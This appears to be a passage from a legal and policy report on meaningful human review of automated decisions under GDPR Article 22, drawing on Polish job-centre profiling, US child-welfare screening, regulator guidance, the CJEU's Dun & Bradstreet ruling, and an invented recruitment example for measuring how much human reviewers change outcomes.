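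Counsellors were formally allowed to change the profile, and the software had a function for it. They changed 0.58% of all profiles, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. At that rate, the recruiters in the example would overturn about 17 of their 3,000 labels.

The counsellors do not seem to have trusted the software very much, which makes automation bias a less likely explanation for their reluctance to override it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, likewise found that staff were critical of the system but reluctant to override its results. They attribute this reluctance more to government policy and working conditions than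 to faith in computers.

Changing a profile took effort and carried some risk, while leaving it alone required nothing. To make a change, the counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed the handbook's warning about recorded changes, highlighted in green.

She also had little time. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. One understaffed office told researchers that it processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. In December 2014, the average interview nationally took 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor was supposed to ask. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

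The Polish experience also shows a weakness in the EU AI Act's remedy for automation bias, which is to require providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. More awareness would not help a counsellor who already thinks a profile is wrong but has four minutes and a ministry checking her changes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points out that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system.

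### Influence that the log does not show

The 0.58% figure understates how much Polish counsellors influenced the outcome, because they could affect the result before the software calculated it. The interview questions sounded open, but the counsellor had to match each reply to an option on a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. If someone said she would commute three hours a day for a good salary, for example, the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as being ready to commute.

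The list of 22 reasons for not finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless client she might tick "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, or "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. None of these human judgments appears in the log as an override, although they have serious consequences.

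An employer could have the same problem if its recruiters rate an interview and the software turns the ratings into a score. A recruiter who wants to invite someone may rate her higher. The log then shows perfect agreement between human and machine, although the recruiter made the decision.

This hidden influence gave unemployed people little protection. Some of those the researchers interviewed did not know that a profiling interview was taking place or which profile they had received, and they could not correct answers they had never seen. Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, criticised the system for its lack of transparency and discriminatory effects.

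The study is limited evidence about the GDPR, which applied only during the system's last year or so. It concerns a public service under close ministerial supervision, and a private employer may treat its staff differently. The rate of changes also does not show how many profiles were wrong. If the software had been right in 99.5% of cases, changing 0.58% of profiles would have been about right. The job centres' opinion of the system makes such accuracy hard to believe, but it does not establish the actual error rate.

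### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare agency in the United States behaved differently. They took calls about children who might be in danger and decided whether to "screen in" each case for investigation. Software showed them an estimated risk score for the child.

Researchers studied real decisions by an agency's screeners, whose risk-scoring tool had shown them some incorrect scores. The researchers could tell which scores were wrong, which is rare outside a laboratory. Screeners changed their behaviour after the agency introduced the tool, so they were not just ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

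In the majority of these cases, the screeners overrode the recommendation appropriately. They also avoided missing children whose risk the score had underestimated.

The same research found that disparities by race and social class neither grew nor shrank significantly after the tool was introduced. They were smaller than they would have been if the agency had acted on the algorithm alone, which the researchers attribute to human decisions that relied on more than the score. Screeners did not override the score more often for one group than for another. The professionals in the JRC experiment, by contrast, let their own preferences influence whom they chose.

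This is the best evidence here that a person can be a real safeguard, but it comes from one agency. It does not show that the screeners would have noticed a subtler fault, such as a score slightly too high for everyone in a certain neighbourhood. It may also be an exception, since Green (2022) concludes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms.

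### Why the Polish and American results differ

The results differ partly because the Polish rate covers all profiles, right and wrong, while the American finding covers only scores known to be wrong. A screener who overrode every wrong score and no correct ones would still have a low override rate if mistakes were rare. The Polish counsellors could therefore have been just as good at spotting errors, though this is unlikely.

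The working conditions probably explain more. The Polish counsellors had to justify their overrides, but some American overrides needed a supervisor's approval, which is arguably the greater obstacle. The difference may lie in who checked the overrides. A supervisor in the same office can discuss a case while it is still open, whereas a distant ministry that stores every change can only ask about it later, when the counsellor may have forgotten her reasons. An employer that wants a second opinion on overrides would do better to copy the American arrangement.

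The information a reviewer has also matters. A call screener can compare the score with the caller's account. The Polish counsellor met the person face to face and should have known even more, but with four minutes and a list of fixed answers, she had little chance to use that information. Many interviews also took place in shared offices without privacy, where few people would volunteer that they had a criminal record or an illness.

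The two groups may also have feared different mistakes. If a screener dismisses a call and a child is hurt, people will ask why she relied on a number. If a counsellor left someone in the third profile, that person lost access to training and could not appeal, but the counsellor was unlikely to be blamed. This is speculation, since neither study measured fear of blame. A recruiter's position looks closer to the counsellor's, because rejected applicants seldom complain, while a bad hire stays in the office for years.

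*How context matters* (2025), the most recent work on Poland, generalises from such conditions. It notes that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits that lead people to rely too much on automated decisions. Its framework covers policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology. On this view, an employer must do more than test whether its recruiters are susceptible to automation bias, because the same recruiter might catch errors in one department and approve everything in another.

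### When people follow too much or too little

People defer too much when disagreeing has drawbacks for them and agreeing does not, when they are short of time, and when the output confirms what they already believed. The first two conditions can make people defer completely even if they think the software is bad. The third can lead to too much deference even in a well-run office where people have plenty of time.

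People seem to defer too little to a machine when they believe they have insight it lacks. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they judged individual cases better than software could, and doubted that it could rate an interview. They were more willing to accept AI support for trivial decisions than for important ones. Their confidence is reasonable if they have met the applicant, but it was misplaced in the experiment, where they had met no applicants and had no information beyond what the models had. They received no feedback, so they could not learn when their confidence was justified.

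Reviewers who defer too little to software can also hurt applicants. If the software correctly notices relevant experience under an unusual job title and recommends "invite", a recruiter who trusts only her own first impression may still reject the applicant. Article 22 does not help the applicant in that case, because a human made the decision.

A reviewer is most likely to help an applicant when the file itself shows the mistake, such as a driving licence the software failed to read, and the recruiter opens the file. A reviewer is much less likely to catch a skewed score. If the software takes four points from every woman, each score still looks plausible to a recruiter who reads the applications one at a time. Finding the skew requires comparing the results for men and women as groups, which the employer's analysts or an auditor can do but a recruiter cannot do from her queue.

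Automation bias is also difficult to prove in an individual case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the correct outcome of many decisions is hard, perhaps impossible, to identify. The JRC could count sums, but a court considering a rejected applicant has no comparable measure of how well she would have done the job. It can only examine how the recruiter reached the decision.

### What organisations say about their own checks

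The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations that had adopted AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight.

These figures cover every kind of AI, including uses that involve no decision about a person, such as when a marketing department checks an output by proofreading a generated leaflet. The survey also records what the organisation believes or is willing to say, and the person answering at head office may not know how long a reviewer spends on each file.

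Other statistics in the assessment also rely on how organisations describe their own systems. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, as did 10% of large firms. The ICO defines automated decisions as those made without meaningful human involvement, and notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. It infers that automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement, but this depends on that involvement being meaningful. If the reviewers at some of these firms work like the Polish counsellors, the firms are making automated decisions without reporting them.

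Surveys do not use the term "automated decision-making" consistently. A Bank of England survey cited by the ICO found that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, while only 2% were fully autonomous. Under the ICO's definition, a system with a meaningful human role would not count towards the 55%. Comparing such percentages therefore requires knowing what respondents were asked.

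The ICO's 2026 recruitment report is better evidence because the regulator obtained information from more than 30 employers and looked at how they used their tools. The ICO could therefore compare what employers believed about their tools with what managers did, as in the case of the manager who only glanced at candidates marked red. The report does not give a rate for the whole labour market, because the sample was too small and the ICO did not choose it to be representative.

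Polish counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, but 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. With 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, the overall rate works out at between one and two changed profiles per caseload. Yet about half of the counsellors could truthfully have said that they had overruled the computer. Similarly, an applicant who asks an employer whether its recruiters can overrule the software, or ever have, may learn very little about her own chances from a true answer.

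## Measuring how much the human changes

An employer that says its recruiters decide about the 3,000 labelled applications can test the claim with data. Using only the log, it can count how often the recruiters changed a label. To find out whether they changed the right ones, somebody has to establish which labels were wrong. The employer can also alter some labels and see whether the decisions change with them. All the results below are invented, as is the rest of the recruitment example.

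### Errors before and after review

Suppose two experienced colleagues reread the files without seeing the labels or the decisions and judge each applicant against the written criteria for the job. A label counts as wrong if it differs from the answer this panel agrees on. The panel finds 240 wrong labels among the 3,000, or 8%. The recruiters had changed 60 labels, 45 of them rightly and 15 wrongly.

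| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ files reviewed | 60 ÷ 3,000 = 2% |
| Share of machine errors caught | Right overrides ÷ wrong labels | 45 ÷ 240 = 19% |
| Share of overrides that are right | Right overrides ÷ all overrides | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| Error rate after review | (Wrong labels − right overrides + wrong overrides) ÷ files reviewed | (240 − 45 + 15) ÷ 3,000 = 7% |

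The recruiters missed 195 wrong labels and changed 15 correct ones to wrong ones, so 210 applicants still had the wrong label. A week's work by four people reduced the error rate by one percentage point.

The override rate says little by itself, because it is low both when the software is good and when the reviewer is passive. Three teams could each override 60 of 3,000 labels with very different results:

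| Team | Wrong labels | Right overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiters in the example | 240 | 45 | 19% | 210 |
| Careful recruiters with better software | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| Recruiters who override at random | 240 | 5 | 2% | 290 |

The other measures can mislead too. A recruiter who reversed every label would catch all 240 errors but turn 2,760 correct labels into wrong decisions. One who made a single obvious correction all week would be right on every override but miss 239 errors. The employer therefore needs to know both the share of errors caught and the share of overrides that were right. Since there are only two possible answers, each wrong override cancels out a right one, and review lowers the error rate only if more than half of the overrides are right.

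The direction of the overrides also matters. Suppose the recruiters changed 40 labels from "reject" to "invite" and 20 from "invite" to "reject". The software had labelled 2,520 applicants "reject" and 480 "invite", so the recruiters overturned 1.6% of the unfavourable labels and 4.2% of the favourable ones. Applicants labelled "invite" were therefore more likely to have their label changed than those labelled "reject", a difference that is not visible in the overall rate of 2%.

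At seven minutes a file, rereading every file would take each member of the panel 350 hours. Rereading only the 60 overrides and a random sample of 300 files in which the recruiters agreed with the label would take each member 42 hours. If 20 of those 300 labels are wrong, the best estimate is that the recruiters missed 196 errors. But with a sample of this size, the number missed could be anywhere from about 130 to about 300, so the share caught could be anywhere between 13% and 26%.

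The panel can also be mistaken, since nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done the job. If its members cannot agree on a file, the employer should exclude it and report the number of excluded files. A large number would suggest the criteria are too vague to apply consistently.

None of these measures covers the 7,000 applicants below the cut-off. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select into the reviewer's work, so that she cannot blindly trust the selection. The employer could check its cut-off the same way, by giving the recruiters 100 random files from the 7,000 without a score or label. If they would have invited four of these applicants, the cut-off may have excluded about 280 people who deserved an interview, with a plausible range of 110 to 690.

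### Planting wrong labels

An employer can avoid much of the argument about which labels are wrong by adding errors itself. The Dutch regulator describes a "mystery shopping" exercise in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether the assessor notices. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists a similar exercise as an option.

Suppose the panel picks 50 closed applications from people it would clearly have invited, changes the names, and labels every application "reject". The employer mixes them into the recruiters' ordinary work over the week. The recruiters correct ten of the 50 labels, or 20%.

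With only 50 files, chance could account for a good part of that result. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95 times out of 100. One common formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p*, the number of files *n* and the constant *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

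For *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so the employer can be fairly confident that its recruiters miss most errors of this kind. With 200 planted files and the same share, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

The result depends on which errors the employer plants. Recruiters will catch more of them if the CV plainly contradicts the label than if the software has slightly undervalued someone's experience, so it makes sense to copy mistakes the software actually made. The employer should also use closed or synthetic files, because a recruiter who follows a false "reject" on a live application harms a real person.

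The log can then help explain the misses. If the recruiters never opened the CV in 32 of the 40 files they got wrong, a longer deadline will probably help more than a talk about automation bias. If they opened every CV and still agreed with the label, the label may have swayed them.

### Swapping the label

To measure how strongly the label sways a decision, the employer has to show recruiters the same file with different labels. Comparing decisions in the log overstates the label's effect. In the ordinary week, the recruiters rejected 98% of the applicants labelled "reject" and 4% of those labelled "invite", a difference of 94 percentage points. But most of the labels were correct, so even recruiters who never saw them would have rejected a larger share of the first group.

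In a label-swap test, two recruiters judge each of 100 closed applications separately. One sees the label "reject" and the other sees "invite", and chance determines who sees which. The effect of the label is:

P(reject | labelled reject) − P(reject | labelled invite)

P is the share of files that recruiters reject under each label. The effect is zero if the label makes no difference and 100 points if recruiters always follow it. If they reject 90% of the files labelled "reject" and 40% of the same files labelled "invite", the effect is 50 points. Treating the 200 decisions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 39 to 61 points.

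If no recruiter deliberately does the opposite of what the label recommends, the figures imply that recruiters would reject 40% of applicants and invite 10% regardless of the label. The label decides the outcome for the remaining half.

An effect of 50 points overall can still differ between good and weak applicants. Suppose the panel would have invited half of the 100 people. When the label was "reject", the recruiters turned down all 50 weak applicants and 40 of the 50 good ones. When it was "invite", they accepted all the good applicants but still turned down 40 of the weak ones. These recruiters do exercise judgment, but mostly against applicants, since they corrected 80% of the wrong "invite" labels and only 20% of the wrong "reject" labels.

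A third version with no label would show how much each label changes the decisions. If recruiters reject 55% of the files when they see no label, the "reject" label raises the rejection rate by 35 percentage points and the "invite" label lowers it by 15. The Dutch regulator recommends regularly having assessors make a decision without the algorithm, and those decisions could serve as the comparison.

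Decisions on closed files have no consequences, and recruiters who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the effect in a busy week is probably larger than 50 points. The planted errors do not have this weakness. Letting one recruiter judge both versions can also distort the result, because she may remember her first answer.

### Why no override rate is a legal threshold

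The GDPR sets no minimum override rate, and neither the Dutch nor the British regulator has proposed one. The Dutch draft describes the frequency of overrides as a starting point for further investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, in the final version the regulator also expects organisations to monitor how often overrides occur.

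The ICO, the British regulator, looks at how the reviewer works. In 2019, it wrote that reviewers must "weigh up" and "interpret" a recommendation. Data Protection Report explains that the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may then count as solely automated. Because both conditions must be met, a recruiter who agrees with 98% of labels would not be flagged if she can show how she assessed each file.

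A threshold would also fit poorly with a right that belongs to each person. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists criteria, none of them numerical, that the human should apply in every decision about a person. The ICO also says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. The panel that rereads 360 files can therefore test the recruiters' work but cannot replace it in the other 2,640.

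An internal target for overrides, set to keep recruiters alert, would probably do harm. Suppose the employer requires them to override 5% of labels, or 150 files. They have found 60 that they want to change, so they need another 90. If they pick these at random from the files where they had agreed with the label, about six of the extra overrides will be right and 84 wrong. Wrong decisions would rise from 210 to 288, more than the 240 the software would have made alone. Recruiters would presumably choose borderline files instead, but they would still be changing decisions to meet a quota.

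An accuracy target is more sensible. In its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method, target accuracy and tolerance for errors when humans test a system. Recruiters cannot meet such a target by overriding labels arbitrarily, though they could meet it by doing nothing if the software is accurate enough.

### When the machine is expected to do better

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, argued that the regulators' test implies that a system expected to outperform humans must always count as "solely" automated. They wrote that meaningful human input is very difficult when the system is legitimately expected to decide better than a person, and that routinely disagreeing with it would be "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful".

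The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose the software is wrong about 8% of applicants, a recruiter working alone is wrong about 12%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The recruiter and the software will disagree on 18% of applicants, and the recruiter will be right in only 39% of those cases. If she overrules the software whenever she disagrees, the error rate rises from 8% to her own 12%.

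But a recruiter who is less accurate overall than the software can still improve the result if she overrules its label only when she has a good reason, for instance because it missed a driving licence. The recruiters in the example were right in 75% of their overrides, which does not require them to be more accurate than the software overall. The argument against overruling the software is strongest when the human and the machine answer the same question from the same data, as in the JRC experiment. Most of the professionals there would have earned more by following the advice.

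As the software improves, recruiters can make fewer useful overrides. If only 15 of the 3,000 labels were wrong, they would have to correct all 15 just to make up for the 15 correct labels they wrongly changed.

The word "always" still seems too strong, because a person can meet the Working Party's test and agree with an accurate machine nearly every time. An employer has a harder problem if it justifies buying the software by saying that the software judges applicants better than its recruiters do, and then tells a regulator that the recruiters make the decisions. It would have to explain what the recruiters contribute that the software cannot. Veale and colleagues suggest designing systems that let people add to the machine's results. In recruitment, this could mean asking the recruiter to find facts the software did not have instead of reassessing its score.

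### What to record

Veale and colleagues also ask how a controller could document human input in a form it might give to the person concerned. They point to a French rule under which public bodies must tell people "the degree and the mode of contribution" of an algorithm to an administrative decision. An employer is not subject to that rule, but it could hardly explain how and how much an algorithm contributed to a decision without records made at the time.

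For each file, the employer should record:

- the label and score, and which version of the software produced them
- when the recruiter opened and closed the file, and which documents she opened
- whether she saw the application or the label first, and any provisional choice she made before seeing the label
- her decision and her reasons, whether she agreed with the label or departed from it

Average time per file is a poor substitute for the individual times. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on two thirds of her files and about nine minutes on the rest has an average of 3.2 minutes, exactly as planned. Long times can also mislead, because a file may stay open during lunch. Recording which documents she opened makes it easier to tell whether she was reviewing the file or had just left it open.

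Reviewers need to give reasons even when they agree with an output, because agreement alone doesn't show whether they assessed the case or merely approved it. Under the Dutch draft, assessors should be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an output, and The DPO Centre, a consultancy, advises recording the reasoning either way. But a recruiter can paste "does not meet requirements" into 2,000 files. A simple check is to give a colleague ten reasons and the ten applications they belong to, in random order, and ask her to match them. If she can't, the reasons are weak evidence that anyone assessed the applications individually.

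Under the ICO's toolkit, organisations should log overrides, the reasons for them and what the reviewer considered. They should also report to senior management and have a way to re-examine decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. The EDPS (2026) says oversight should be "clearly defined, properly documented" in all cases, with more formal processes where the risk to people is high. The EDPS checklist also includes performance indicators and root-cause analysis after a failure, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

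### Why the controller has to prove it

Article 5(2) requires controllers to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR's basic principles, but Article 22 is not itself one of them. Article 24 fills most of that gap by requiring the controller to take measures to ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that processing complies with the whole regulation. The controller must consider the risks to people and update the measures where necessary. An employer that says Article 22 does not apply because a human decided should therefore have evidence of what the human did.

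The Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected Uber to show what its review team had contributed. In its recruitment review, the ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they had stopped hiring managers with many applications from relying too heavily on scores.

A good result in the label-swap test makes it more credible that the recruiters generally use their own judgment, but it does not show that anyone considered the applicant who scored 54. If the log shows that the recruiter had her file open for nine seconds, read no attachment and gave no reason, the employer will struggle to prove involvement in her case, however well the team did in the test. If the recruiter read the CV for six minutes and noted that the applicant lacked a required language, the employer has good evidence of involvement even if the team's override rate is low.

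The employer can describe the planned measures in its impact assessment before the software goes live and add the results later. It should keep poor results too. A planted-error test in which recruiters caught 20% of the errors is awkward evidence, but an employer that then doubled the time recruiters had for each file can at least show that it acted on the result.

### The recruiters are data subjects too

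If an employer logs how long a named recruiter spent on each file, what she opened and how often she was wrong, the log is personal data about her, so the GDPR protects her as well. The employer needs a lawful basis for the monitoring, has to tell her about it and must limit what it collects and how long it keeps the data. The employer can tell recruiters that some files contain planted errors without revealing which. Article 88 also allows member states to adopt more specific rules for employees' data, so the requirements may differ between countries.

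Measuring recruiters can also weaken the independence it is supposed to test, so the results may reflect their caution about being monitored. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring may make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly.

Individual results are unreliable in any case. With 50 planted errors and four recruiters, each sees 12 or 13. A recruiter who corrects three of 12 has caught 25%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 53%, so the test can't reliably distinguish her from a colleague who corrected one or five. The employer could use such figures to offer feedback and training, but should keep them out of appraisals. If its software automatically cut her bonus or dismissed her based on these figures, and nobody properly considered her case, she could invoke Article 22 herself.

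## Providing human review after an automated decision

The software refused all 7,000 applicants with scores below 50 before anyone saw their files, so better recruiters cannot help them. These refusals are solely automated decisions, so they are unlawful unless one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. If the employer relies on the contract or consent exception, it must offer each of these applicants a human review afterwards.

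### When software may decide alone

The contract exception is the employer's most promising argument, if it can show that the software was necessary. The volume of 10,000 applications supports that argument, but four recruiters working six hours a day, and spending seven minutes on each of the 7,000 unseen files, would finish in about seven weeks. A court could consider that slow and expensive and still not find the software necessary. The employer might also have reduced the number less intrusively with a short list of required qualifications.

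The contract exception covers a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", which need not be the organisation that calculates the score. This wording helps credit agencies, which usually have no contract with the people they score. According to *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a note from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one could argue that the automated decision is necessary for a lender and a borrower to enter into their contract.

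According to the same note, consent is problematic in lending because, as with job applicants, people who refuse it would probably lose out. An employer could make its applicants' consent more credible by having recruiters assess everyone who refuses and giving them the same chance of an interview as those who consent, but it would need enough recruiters to assess them all.

Under the third exception, a member state cannot simply declare a type of scoring lawful. Its law must contain safeguards and must not settle in advance how to balance the two sides' interests, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* points out. Article 40 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR uses this exception to permit some automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or public task, but only if they do not rest on profiling. The employer's software profiles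 applicants, so a similar rule would not help the employer.

The safeguards in Article 22(3) include the rights to obtain human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting a decision is more than obtaining human intervention or objecting to the result in general terms. On that view, an employer that has a recruiter look at an applicant's file and accepts a letter from her must also address her reasons for thinking the result is wrong.

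### Telling people that a machine decided

People are unlikely to ask for a review of an automated decision unless they know there was one. The employer must give the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, which may be weeks before the refusal. The GDPR does not expressly require the refusal e-mail to repeat the notice, and few people will remember a paragraph in a privacy statement. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 people, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). The employer should therefore state in the e-mail that software alone made the decision and explain how to reach a person who can change it.

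Some organisations cannot give this notice because they do not realise they make such decisions. The Dutch regulator, the AP, examined a sample of debt collection agencies that use AI, for instance to estimate the chance of recovering a debt. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* ("AP sees possible risks in debt collectors' use of AI") reports that the regulator thinks there is a real chance that agencies unknowingly make prohibited, fully automated decisions. An agency that is unaware of these decisions also has no procedure for reviewing them.

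### The refused phone contract

The main judgment on what a controller must explain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her finances as not sound enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It had disclosed a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that this was too little for her to understand how the score came about.

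CK had won, but she received nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought D&B had already done enough. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. In the expert's view, the minimum was:

- the personal data that D&B had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
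- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the applicant's, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal apparently treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

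The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much information CK could demand. The CJEU held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and what result it produced. The explanation mentioned in Recital 71 therefore has a basis in a binding article. The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the safeguards, since a person cannot properly state her view on a decision or contest it without understanding the reasons for it. It also compared language versions of "meaningful information". The Dutch wording means useful information and the Romanian means relevant information, while the English and German can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

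The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", even if the system is complicated. Supplying only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the operator may have received a different profile from the one D&B showed her. If the Vienna court confirms this, D&B must explain how it arrived at the profile the operator received. Similarly, an employer cannot answer an applicant with a general brochure about its software if the version used to reject her worked differently.

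The CJEU held that a controller that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and may order full or partial disclosure. Austria's data protection law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

This procedure protects people against blanket refusals, but it is slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. An applicant hoping for an interview next month therefore depends on the employer to explain the decision voluntarily.

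### What the explanation should contain

In April 2026 the AP published a 31-page draft that turned these principles into practical advice, and opened it to comments until 26 May. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the draft separates a general explanation from a personal one. The general explanation goes to everybody, usually before the decision, and covers the kinds of data the organisation may use and their overall weight. The personal explanation is given on request and covers the data used in that person's case, how much each factor counted, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the decision.

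The AP wants organisations to present the explanation in layers. The first contains the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data, and a second contains the detail. It also wants plain statements and, following an Amsterdam court ruling, advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which leave unclear what happened. PPC Land quotes the draft's example of a bad explanation, which tells a loan applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1".

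Under this guidance, the employer might write to the applicant who scored 49: "You needed 50 points. You scored 49 mainly because the software found no customer service experience. With one year of it, you would have scored 56." If she had worked at a hotel for two years under the title "guest relations", she would know to contest the finding that she had no customer service experience.

The last sentence of that message is a comparative, or counterfactual, explanation, of the kind the CJEU suggested. Such an explanation can reveal discrimination. In a Finnish case described in the draft, a man asked why a system had rejected his loan application and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. But many changes could have reversed the decision, and the organisation chooses which ones to mention. If the lender had told him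 only how much more he would have needed to earn, he would probably never have suspected discrimination.

How much an organisation can explain depends on the model. In the AP's simplest example, a model predicts a house price as €100,000 plus €5,000 for every square metre, so the effect of size on the price is clear. Models with many interacting factors need additional techniques, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each factor contributed to a particular result. The AP cites an interdisciplinary study that found none of the available techniques complete enough for a person to check the decision. This seems stricter than the CJEU's suggestion that a comparison might be sufficient. But the CJEU only said that the Vienna court could reach that conclusion about CK's profile, so an employer with a more complex model should not assume that one comparison will always be enough.

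The AP sees no adequate technique yet for explaining the decisions of the most opaque models. It expects organisations to check, before they start using a model, whether they will be able to explain its decisions. A large language model's own account of its answer does not count as such an explanation. If the model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, that justifies the answer but does not show how the model produced it.

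An employer may worry that applicants will fill their CVs with the right keywords once they know what the software looks for. The AP accepts that a concrete risk of manipulation or a genuine trade secret can justify a shorter explanation, but a general concern is not enough, and the employer must still give some explanation. The employer could disclose that customer service experience counted most and withhold the list of words the software recognises, as long as it tells the applicant that the explanation is incomplete and why.

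The AP does not appear to have published a final version of the draft guidance yet. It promised one "later this year" in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme entry for a workshop at a data protection conference in May 2026.

### From the request to the answer

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the employer normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more for complex or numerous requests if it says so within the first month. If the interviews take place three weeks after the refusals, the employer can meet the deadline and still answer too late. An applicant should therefore ask for the explanation and the human review in the same message. The employer could also set itself a shorter deadline, before the last interview slot is filled.

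The employer usually has to answer a request free of charge, but it can refuse an excessive one. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports that the CJEU ruled in March 2026, in a case concerning the German optical company Brillen Rottler, that an access request made only to claim compensation may be excessive. The ruling should not affect an applicant who wants somebody to reconsider her application, because her purpose is different.

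The reviewer then has to do more than run the software again. With the same data and the same version, most systems will produce the same 49, which doesn't show that the score was right. A second run is useful after somebody has corrected the data. If the reviewer enters the two years in "guest relations" as customer service experience and the score rises to 63, the mistake affected the result. But the applicant may object to the criteria, for example because the software deducted points for a career break. A second run can't answer that objection because it applies the same criteria, so the reviewer needs the authority to set the score aside.

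That authority can be hard to find when two companies contribute to a decision. D&B's staff could have corrected CK's score but could not have given her a phone contract, which the operator's staff could have offered without knowing how D&B had calculated the score. A person in CK's position may need help from both companies. An employer that rents its software should specify in the rental contract who will give the reviewer the missing information, and how quickly.

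Article 22(3) does not expressly require the reviewer to give reasons. However, Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment", which can be read to include the reviewer's conclusion. Without reasons, the applicant can't tell whether anyone considered her hotel job. A useful answer would address each point she raised and identify the documents the reviewer read. If the employer takes no action on her request, Article 12(4) requires it to tell her within a month why it hasn't acted and that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

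If the reviewer agrees with her, the employer has to offer her an interview as well as change her status. It should also correct the underlying data, or the software may make the same mistake when she applies again. If the employer infringed the GDPR, she may be able to claim compensation under Article 82 for losses that an interview can't repair.

### How the later review differs

An applicant does not have to do anything to get the protection of human review if a recruiter reads her file before the decision. If review is available only after an automated refusal, she has to notice the mistake, understand it, write to the employer and wait. The refusal stands in the meantime, as the suspensions of Uber's drivers did.

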